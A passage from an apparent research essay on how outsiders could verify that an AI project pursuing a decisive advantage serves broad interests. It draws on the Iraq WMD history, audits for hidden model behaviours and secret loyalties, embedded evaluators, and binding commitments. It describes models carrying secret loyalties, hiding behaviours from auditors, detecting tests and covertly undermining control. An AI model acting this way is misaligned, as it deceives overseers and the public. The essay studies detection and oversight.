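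They also calculated what a real partner would have earned. Averaged over all the later messages, a liar would have made $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a partner who took the money without lying. In the next four rounds, the liar would have made $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48. Lying therefore gained about $7 over the first two rounds and lost about $10 over the next four, so it paid only if the game ended early. A project close to a decisive advantage might need the world's trust for only a few more months, and if it succeeded, it might never suffer the later losses.

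Trust was probably easier to recover in the experiment than it would be for an AI project, because participants saw their partner's good behaviour even when they refused to deal with the partner. A government that cut off contact with a project might never see that the project had reformed. On the other hand, the deceived participants had passed money more often in the early rounds, so more of them had lost money. Schweitzer and colleagues did not vary the losses separately from the lies, so part of the lasting distrust could come from the losses.

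### Iraq's true denial

Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq truthfully said that it had no weapons of mass destruction, but few governments believed it. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that new admissions by Iraq's leaders about their weapons made other countries less likely to lift sanctions, but so did continued denial.

Under the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes completely and verifiably, and tied sanctions relief to compliance. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), in a lecture on Iraqi records and the private archives of officials on both sides, described the argument that followed in Baghdad. The weapons scientists wanted to confess everything at once because they could hardly hide programmes with thousands of employees. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil,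 overruled them, so Iraq would declare only what it thought the outside world already knew.

UN inspectors soon photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), offered Iraq a chance to save face by suggesting that it had misread the resolution. Iraq insisted that it had no such programme, but admitted it had one a few days later.

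Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that the inspectors didn't know about, and it destroyed them in secret. Several officials later explained independently that they had feared an attack on the regime if they admitted to even more weapons. But the inspectors had to account for every warhead, and Iraq could never fully prove that it had disarmed because it had burned, blown up or buried the evidence. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on attempts to coerce Iraq, quotes a later CIA finding that Baghdad had also disposed of most of the records that could have confirmed the destruction.

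In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was almost certainly hiding things to keep its future options open, rather than from fear of revealing past misconduct. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgement was sensible at the time. She objects that nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq became more cooperative, even though UN inspectors privately told Washington and London in 1992 that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that what remained was essentially accounting.

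By 1995 the inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Kamil warned that after a full confession they would reopen every file, because Iraq had hidden biological weapons among its chemical declarations. So Iraq admitted making large quantities of biological agents but denied putting them into weapons, which was hardly believable. In August, Kamil fled to Jordan. Not knowing what he would reveal, the regime boxed up its hidden documents, left them in a henhouse on his farm, and hinted that the inspectors should look there.

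The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been "a genuine attempt to come clean". But in 1995, the documents described bombs and missile warheads that the UN had not suspected, which strengthened the view that Iraq was a skilled deceiver that confessed only when caught.

Iraq sent the Security Council a new weapons declaration in December 2002. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002) attributed American wariness partly to earlier declarations that had been incomplete and misleading. The wariness was reasonable, because a government that had denied real programmes for years would probably deny having weapons whether or not it had any. Its denial was therefore almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and the mistake was to treat it as evidence that the weapons existed.

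Even some of Saddam's senior officials didn't believe him when he said there were no weapons, and Braut-Hegghammer found records in which Saddam and others kept asking whether any programmes were still active. Ministers pleaded with their staff to cooperate with inspectors, but some employees hid centrifuge designs in their gardens. A leader who decides to tell the truth may be unable to vouch for his whole organisation. An AI project with a history of concealment could have the same difficulty, especially if it had quietly deleted a dangerous model and the records that could show what it was.

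Iraq's lies explain why outsiders doubted its denial better than they explain the decision to invade. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that the United States gave Iraq little reason to be honest. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official policy. Iraqi leaders came to believe that sanctions would continue whether or not they let inspectors in. Some analysts also think Saddam wanted Iran to believe that he was still armed, though the chapter finds no new evidence for this.

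### What one liar costs the others

Iraq's deception also changed how inspectors treated other countries. The IAEA had inspected Iraq before 1991 but missed a large nuclear programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors much more access and now applies in many countries. Most of these countries had honest governments, which had to accept more intrusion because of what Iraq had done but also gained a better way to show they were honest.

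A lie by one AI project could damage others if outsiders think the projects resemble one another. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that 80% or only 20% of the industry's projects have broad aims, which gives any one project a 50% chance of having a broad aim. The outsider then catches project A in a lie, which again has a 10% chance of happening if A has a broad aim and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The chance that only 20% of projects have broad aims rises from 50% to 70%, and the chance that project B has a broad aim falls from 50% to 38%, even though B hasn't said or done anything.

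Project B can recover most of this loss by admitting inspectors as well as claiming to serve everyone. The chance that its aim is broad then rises to 80%, compared with 87% if A had never lied. If B only makes the claim, the chance stays at about 40%. A scandal elsewhere therefore does the most harm to an honest project that can offer only a promise. The unresolved dispute over OpenAI's founding mission may already have made similar promises from other companies less persuasive.

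When one project is caught lying, trust in the others should suffer less if they have different leaders, investors and governments. An honest project might even benefit from a competitor's disgrace if it had already accepted checks that the competitor refused. But it can't easily restore trust by making more emphatic promises, because a dishonest project can make them too.

### Secrecy and lying

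When a project refuses to describe its technology, outsiders know that they lack information, whereas a lie gives them a false belief to act on. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a similar division in economic theory between models of cheap talk, in which speakers can lie freely, and models of "verifiable disclosure", in which they can withhold information but can't lie about it.

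If every project could prove its true aims without any disadvantage to itself, staying silent could look nearly as bad as lying. The most benevolent projects would offer proof, which would make the silent ones look worse on average. The best of the silent ones would then have a reason to offer proof too, and so on, until outsiders assumed the worst about any project that stayed silent.

Real disclosure can hurt whoever discloses, so people can have innocent reasons to keep quiet. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks a firm should do but won't say until it hires her as a manager, because she would lose her bargaining power. The firm has no reason to read her refusal as a hint about either task. Similarly, an AI project that publishes its methods may help a rival catch up, whether the project is broad or narrow. If 70% of broad projects and 90% of narrow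 ones kept their methods secret, an outsider who thought a project had a 50% chance of being broad should lower that only to 44% on learning of its secrecy. A discovered lie alone would lower it to 17%.

Fear of theft is a good reason to withhold model weights or training methods. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the names of the people who control the project, the rules for removing them, or their plans if it gets far ahead, because a rival could not use this information to build an AGI. An outsider should therefore be more suspicious when a project withholds this information than when it keeps its technology secret.

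Secrecy can also lead to lying. When a journalist asks whether a company is building a system that could dominate the world, "no comment" may sound like a yes, so the company will be tempted to deny it. Large secrets also need cover stories. In 1991 Iraqi intelligence officers had to invent innocent purposes for big weapons facilities within weeks, and they complained in memos that they couldn't keep up the cover stories for months.

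### The case for hiding a singleton project

The best argument for concealment assumes that the project is benevolent. Its leaders believe that only a singleton can prevent a disastrous arms race, and that if they don't create one, a rival serving narrower interests will. If they announce their plan, foreign governments may sabotage or bomb their data centres, and their own government may seize the project. On this view, the less scrupulous rival would then win because it kept its plan secret, and outsiders who attacked the benevolent project would be acting against their own interests.

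Iraqi officials gave a similar reason for destroying their weapons in secret. The worry had some basis, since their disclosures in 1995 made other governments more suspicious. A project's leaders could also reasonably doubt that a frightened government would distinguish carefully between a broad singleton and a narrow one before it acted.

But hiding the plan gives outsiders better reason to fear it. If a benevolent project would conceal its aim, outsiders can't assume that a project has no such aim just because it hasn't announced one. They have to treat every advanced laboratory as a possible singleton project, and may spy on it or sabotage it earlier than they otherwise would. If they discover the plan, they learn that its leaders want supreme power and are willing to deceive everyone to get it. An attack then looks more justified than it would have if the leaders had announced the plan.

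Concealment may not even make the project safer. Suppose an openly declared project has a 40% chance of being attacked, while a hidden one has a 90% chance if outsiders discover it and no chance if they don't. Hiding is then safer only if the chance of discovery is below about 44%, and large data centres, departing employees and foreign spies could easily push it above that. By this calculation, hiding is safer if the project needs only a short time to finish, which is also when outsiders have the least opportunity to object.

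The argument also treats other people's opposition only as an obstacle. Some governments might attack out of panic or to protect their own power, but others might object because nobody had asked them, or because they had seen a flaw in the plan. The leaders can't learn which objections are sound if they prevent everyone from making them. The leaders may also be deceiving themselves, like the reformers Yudkowsky described, and secrecy would exclude the people best placed to tell them so.

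A project that fears attack has options between full disclosure and deception. It could publish its aims and name its controllers while keeping its designs secret, or explain its plan privately to several governments that don't trust one another. These options carry risks, and a project that expected an immediate attack might reject them. If it lied instead and later gave up the plan, it would be in Iraq's position. Its denials would be true, but outsiders would have good reason to doubt them.

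## What outsiders can verify and what they cannot

An outsider who can't rely on a project's word can break the claim "this project serves everyone" into smaller claims and check some of them. Nobody can check the whole claim, because it combines facts about machines and people with a prediction.

| Claim | How an outsider could check it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | Tests by independent evaluators | The best model may be one they haven't seen |
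| What its computing power is doing | Chip inventories, inspections, power records | These measure the amount of computing, not who benefits |
| What the model favours | Review of training data, audits of the model | A hidden disposition may escape both |
| Who can command it | Access logs, permissions, standing instructions | The controllers may run the logging system |
| What its leaders have decided | Documents, interviews, whistleblowers | A few people can decide without leaving a record |

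Verifying one claim does little to confirm the others. A model with no hidden loyalties would still serve a narrow aim if only one person could give it orders. Inspectors who found that all of a company's chips were doing medical research would not know who would own the medicines.

These checks can establish what a project is able to do and how its controllers have set it up, but not what its leaders will do once they have a decisive advantage. The leaders may not have decided yet. Even if a perfect lie detector showed that a director sincerely plans to hand over control in three years, she could still change her mind or be replaced by someone with other plans.

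### Capabilities and computing power

Outsiders need to know what the AI can do because a false promise is much more dangerous when the project making it has a large lead. Independent experts can test the model, but they may not get to test the version that matters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI also had no obligation to act on what the institute found.

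Evaluators learn more when an AI company shows them unreleased models and internal data, as Anthropic did for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have learned this from Anthropic's released products.

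In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with the company on one point. METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This mild disagreement is some evidence that METR was not simply endorsing what Anthropic told it.

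Computing power is easier to check in some ways, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that relies on this. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

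If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred such clusters working together without loss could do it in 18 days. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists this kind of distributed training among the developments that could defeat the scheme. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in two years, so a limit that was safe when the parties signed could become far too high.

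Chip accounting is also better at detecting training than at showing how people use a finished model. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An inspector measuring power use might struggle to distinguish an AI planning a coup from one planning a vaccination campaign. Outsiders also could not confirm that a project had deleted a dangerous model, since the weights of today's largest open models take up about a terabyte and are easy to copy.

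State projects are harder to inspect than company projects. Governments may refuse to let foreigners into military data centres or classified research programmes, and Barnett points out that the refusal causes trouble even if there is nothing to find, because rivals can't confirm that. Accounting for the chips in commercial data centres could show that a company had no large secret training run, but it would be much weaker evidence that the host country's army had none.

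### What the model favours

An evaluator can look for a hidden disposition in a model's training data, its behaviour, or its internal workings. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that checking the content of the data isn't enough, because data that looks innocent can still pass on a behaviour. Records of who changed the data, and when, may be more useful than the data itself.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI auditor could find hidden behaviours in other models. They made 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models rarely admitted to these behaviours when asked. The auditor, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success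 if any of the ten guesses was right, and they ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers that the investigator begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
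| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three methods that beat ordinary chat all used a second AI to write a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same methods gave no improvement. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped with some groups of models, but none did as well overall as the best methods of questioning. This is encouraging for outsiders who want to check a model without seeing its weights, although a company would still have to allow kinds of access that a normal customer may not have.

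The investigator's success varied widely between behaviours and between models. Using ordinary chat, it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17. The best method succeeded 87% of the time on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group it did little better than ordinary chat. Builders who planned to take power would presumably try to make a model like those in the hardest group.

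The investigator also had advantages in this test, since it knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results can't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides something, and that an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. But human experts with more time and help from a better model would probably do better than Haiku did.

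Outsiders can run some tests without the company's permission. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) compared how AI systems treat controversies about their own makers and about others, and found that some systems play down their makers' controversies. The paper opens with AI companies' assurances, including OpenAI's rule that its assistant must never steer users towards an agenda of its own by leaving things out. Anyone can check a public promise of this kind against the product. But a bias in favour of a company's reputation is very different from a plan to help its chief executive take power, which would presumably be much harder to detect in ordinary use.

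### Detecting a secret loyalty

In tests, auditors without access to a model's internals or training data have failed to detect secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore asks researchers to develop technical defences. It argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company publishes, but not with one designed to escape them.

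The nearest thing to a real case is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 people found that it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the position paper's authors, xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty by the authors' definition, which requires that somebody caused it deliberately. Outsiders discovered the behaviour, but that didn't establish its cause. The effect on people who received the answers could be much the same whether or not anyone intended it.

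One proposed test checks whether a model favors particular people. For example, an evaluator could ask it to review a contract that benefits its maker's chief executive and then an identical contract that benefits an unknown manager. If the model approves the first and finds faults in the second, the evaluator has a reason to investigate. However, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In an earlier auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, direct questioning of models with hidden objectives had mixed success. Examining the model's internals might avoid the problem of test detection, but the evaluator would then have to distinguish a special commitment to the chief executive from ordinary knowledge about a famous person.

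Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about detection. He argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which an AI acquires goals that nobody chose. But he doesn't claim that defending against them is easy, and he expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years.

One of his reasons is that somebody has to benefit from a plot. He counts about 25 people whose possible plots deserve priority, mainly company leaders and senior officials, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to the training systems. Running 100 scenarios for each of the 25, plus an equal number of comparison cases, would take only 5,000 tests. Doing the same for 2,000 people would take 400,000 tests, which an automated evaluator could probably manage. But if 1% of innocent names looked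 suspicious by chance, a list of 2,000 would produce about 20 false leads, so the evaluator would need a second way to check them.

Banerjee also expects that anyone who installs a secret loyalty will use an AI researcher to do it, and will have to instruct that AI in fairly plain language. Defenders could then monitor what people write to the AI, which is easier than understanding a very capable AI's thoughts. They might also be able to repeat the attacker's procedure and learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim. If they trace a loyalty to the person behind it, they can dismiss or prosecute that person. Misalignment has no culprit to remove, so the next training run might go wrong in the same way.

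These advantages belong mostly to defenders inside the company. If the chief executive is the plotter, he runs the organisation that owns the chat logs and can fire the security team that reads them. Banerjee is most worried about company leaders and state actors, and says that senior executives can bypass security and monitoring. A head of state is also much harder to dismiss than a researcher. So his argument is a good reason to let outsiders into the company, but little reassurance for those who have to stay outside.

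His remaining argument works better for outsiders. Someone who has corrupted one company's model probably hasn't corrupted them all, so a government could use the kind of cross-checking between companies that Davidson proposed. This would fail if one company got so far ahead that no other model could check its work, which is also when that company would be approaching a decisive advantage. Banerjee thinks such a lead is more likely than not.

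### Who commands the AI and what its leaders have decided

Even a complete audit of the model would leave out the instructions people give it after training. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave eight leading models identical information about an investment and changed only two sentences, which told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The results suggest that models reporting to the chief executive act in line with that person's own incentives. If so, a model that looked impartial in a laboratory evaluation might behave differently when working for an executive. Evaluators therefore need to see the instructions people use in practice and know who can edit them.

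Access logs can show who retrained the model, changed its instructions or used a version without the usual restrictions. Evaluators can also test directly whether the AI enforces permissions. With the board's agreement, they could suspend a director's authority for an hour and check whether the AI still obeys her.

The controllers may be able to alter the logs, or use an account that never appears in them. Sending each entry to an outside body as it is written would reveal later deletions but not actions the system never recorded. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that companies trust nobody, including executives, by default with access to the training process. A rule requiring two people's approval would help only if an executive couldn't appoint both.

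The leaders' decisions are even harder to check. Minutes, budgets and contracts can contradict a public promise, and interviews can reveal unwritten plans. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers to enforce limits on AI research. He adds that relatively few people can advance the technology, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. There are fewer people to interview once AI can do the research.

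The same thing would make whistleblowing less reliable. Suppose each person who knows of an illegal plan has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is about 98% if 200 people know, but about 18% if ten do. (The percentages are invented, and real colleagues influence one another.) Legal protection and a private way to reach an outsider could increase each person's chance of reporting. If it rose from 2% to 10%, the chance of a report from a group of ten would be about 65%. But protection can't help if the only people who know of the plan are those who made it.

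### Openness and security

Information that proves a project's claims may also help its rivals or attackers. To show that a data centre isn't running a forbidden program, a government might have to reveal how many chips the centre has, what they do and how they connect to the power supply. A hostile visitor could use those facts to plan sabotage. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty they propose could leak sensitive information.

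Sometimes any access that would be enough for the outsider would be unsafe for the project. An honest government and an honest inspector might then fail to agree, even though both would prefer a verified agreement to none. Proof can also expose weakness. If Saddam Hussein was bluffing Iran about having weapons of mass destruction, convincing inspectors that he had none would have ended the bluff.

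METR had to accept this kind of compromise at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

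Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would show competitors how to do the same and so increase the danger METR was warning about. This is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had more than one reasonable interpretation, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

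Some methods reduce the conflict by revealing only the answer an outsider needs. The simplest is to switch the chips off. Barnett mentions that, as a last resort, inspectors from a rival state could confirm that a data centre had no power without learning what its computers had been doing. This would be strong evidence that the chips were not running, but nobody could benefit from using them while they were off.

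A less drastic option is a tamper-resistant device on each chip that reports whether the chip is training a model or running one. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to develop such devices and, in the meantime, give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. The device would protect the company's code because it would reveal nothing else, provided that both sides trusted the device's maker.

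Evaluators could also use a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If an auditor examines a model inside a company and records its fingerprint, an army that later buys the model could show that it was running the same version without giving anybody the weights. The auditor would need some assurance that the machine had computed the fingerprint from the model in use. The auditor also could not tell from a match whether the audit had missed a secret loyalty, or what orders the army was giving.

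When no device can answer the question, a trusted person can examine all the evidence and report only a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for inviting evaluators in, because some of the evidence would help malicious people or competitors. How far the public can trust the conclusion then depends heavily on how the evaluators were chosen and what they are allowed to say.

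### The evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". That month, both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported. By the end of November, both companies had named their first evaluators.

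| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Findings without approval, with some redactions that METR may dispute in public |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
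| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI | Evidence on agreed claims, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI may limit the supporting evidence |

METR has the strongest of these arrangements. Six of its employees have company computers and office space at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. But the article reports that both companies earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worry about companies choosing their own reviewers. Choosing them this way gives reviewers who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

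(METR's November reports on Anthropic came from an earlier project, which McCandlish described as separate from this commitment. They are therefore better evidence of how Anthropic treats reviewers in general than of how the new arrangement works.)

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run.

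OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These exceptions are broad enough that a company acting in bad faith could probably find one for most inconvenient documents. Apollo can't force OpenAI to share a document, but it has the right to explain publicly what it couldn't assess. That right is valuable because it lets Apollo tell readers when a conclusion rests on incomplete evidence.

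The rules about talking to staff are a bigger weakness. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report the chief executive would be unlikely to use that route. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

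Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners, since nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he argues that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge, even if it plausibly satisfies the White House accord. The terms he quotes support him, since an employee can usually talk to colleagues without getting each of them approved.

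Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. Its researchers will help debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that their work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less help in judging the company.

The bigger gap in OpenAI's programme is what it tests. Apollo will examine whether a model could covertly work against its developers' intentions, but a model that faithfully helped its developers take power might easily pass that test. The published plans for the four organisations concentrate on how models behave and the safeguards around them, not on who can give orders or what the leaders intend to do with a decisive advantage. METR has wider access at Anthropic and might learn something about these questions, since its findings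 can cover the company's practices, but it too is there mainly to assess risks from AI systems.

A company's willingness to admit experts on misaligned AI gives outsiders worried about a singleton project only weak evidence that its aim is broad. A company with a narrow aim could admit them with little risk to its plans, and would want their help, because a disobedient AI would endanger its controllers too. Evaluators who could read the board's records and interview anyone in private would threaten those plans much more. METR has proposed private staff interviews as a standard condition for its work with AI companies.

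All of these evaluators also depend on the company's permission for access, whereas a court can order a company to produce documents. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may win, and the lawsuit concerns its handling of safety, not a plan to take power. But the case could bring out internal records that no voluntary evaluator is entitled to see. Such records usually come out long after the events they describe, and a state court would have great difficulty getting similar evidence from a foreign government's AI project.

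## Making the promise binding

Outsiders can't verify what a project's leaders will do with a decisive advantage, but this matters less if the leaders can't use that advantage for themselves. A president who needs five other governments' consent to run the AI is much less dangerous than one who doesn't, whatever he privately wants. Several proposals are meant to constrain a project's leaders in this way. Outsiders should ask who could revoke each constraint, who would notice a breach, and whether it would still hold once the project had a decisive advantage.

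### Why the binding has to come early

War destroys things both sides value, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem. No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so a state that expects to be much stronger next year can't convincingly promise to respect this year's terms. Fearon argues that this inability causes preventive wars, and that a rival's growing power alone would not.

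Suppose two states can divide gains worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, each loses 100 and has an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth 500 − 100 = 400 to each. Sharing equally is worth 500 to each, and they should prefer it. But one of them expects to have AGI and a decisive advantage after the first year, when it could keep all the gains. If it promises to go on sharing, its rival will certainly get 50 in the first year, and another 450 only if the leader keeps its word. If *q* is the chance of that, peace is worth

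50 + 450*q*

to the rival, and it is better than war only if *q* is above about 78%. A rival that was 57% sure of the leader's good faith, like the outsider in the earlier example who had caught a project lying, would do better to attack. The leader can't solve this by being generous now, because even the whole of the first year's gains would be worth only 100. And the leader may be perfectly sincere.

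The numbers are invented, and a rival with nuclear weapons could bargain for much longer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and claims that the commitment problem significantly increases the risk of pre-emptive war.

Powell (2006) argues that when rivals go to war over something they can't divide, the underlying cause is a commitment problem. This would apply to a singleton, since there can be only one supreme authority. Two states could draw lots for supreme command, or take turns, if each could rely on the other to accept the result.

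A company is easier to bind than a state because courts can enforce its contracts. But courts can do this only while the government behind them is stronger than the company. Once a project has a decisive advantage, no outsider can enforce its promises. Any binding constraint must therefore take effect before then and not depend on someone overpowering the project later.

### A share of the wealth

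*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away a large part of any profits that amount to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. A company that signed now would give up little in expectation, because it probably won't earn such profits, and it might gain goodwill. If it did earn them, it would owe the money under a contract that a court could enforce.

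The clause's low expected cost makes it easier to adopt, but it also makes signing a weak signal of a broad aim, since a company that planned to take over the world could sign just as cheaply. The intended recipients would notice if a listed company with published accounts didn't pay. But they might have nothing to collect if the controllers used the AGI to gain power and never sold its services. And a company that could defy every government could ignore the court.

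The clause also gives its beneficiaries no say in what the project does. A family in Kenya could receive $10,000 a year from an AI company and have no vote on whether the payments continued, let alone on what the AI did to their government. A vote would let them protect their income as well as influence the project.

A real example appeared in 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that 5% of the company's shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the initial share price, they would be worth roughly $55 billion or $75 billion, depending on which shares the 5% refers to. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the fund's shares will be non-voting. The fund could do a great deal of good with the money, but it would have no vote with which to block Anthropic's decisions.

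### A share of the ownership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Even strategic rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. He notes that the current system already roughly resembles this. He worries most that a government will seize the company, so he wants legal obstacles to expropriation, repeated public pledges not to nationalise, and data centres in several countries.

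He has two good reasons for relying on shares. Property rights are old and entrenched, and may be more robust than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal stake in defending those rights, and give rivals an alternative to hostility.

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership plausibly has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would have a coefficient of about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population. He admits that people in poor countries would still have very little influence, though their governments or charities could buy shares for them.

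These figures are a much better guide to who owns the company than to who would run it. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000. If the public held 99% of the shares with one vote each, and the founders held 1% with 1,000 votes each, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. He says profits and votes should ideally both be spread widely, but the founders would have to agree to that.

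Under the arrangement, other governments could influence the company by voting their shares, regulating its products at home, putting diplomatic pressure on the host government, and, as a last resort, seizing data centres on their territory if the United States broke the agreement. The United States could still block a dangerous product or shut down development. Nearly all of these powers depend on the company obeying some country's laws. If a company with a decisive advantage stopped counting its shareholders' votes, they would have no recourse.

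One version of the plan could even make a decisive advantage more likely. In that version, governments would help a single company gain "a big lead" by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors, and the company could also buy them. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company is better than several. For an outsider worried about a singleton, several companies seem clearly safer, because they could check one another's systems, as Davidson suggested.

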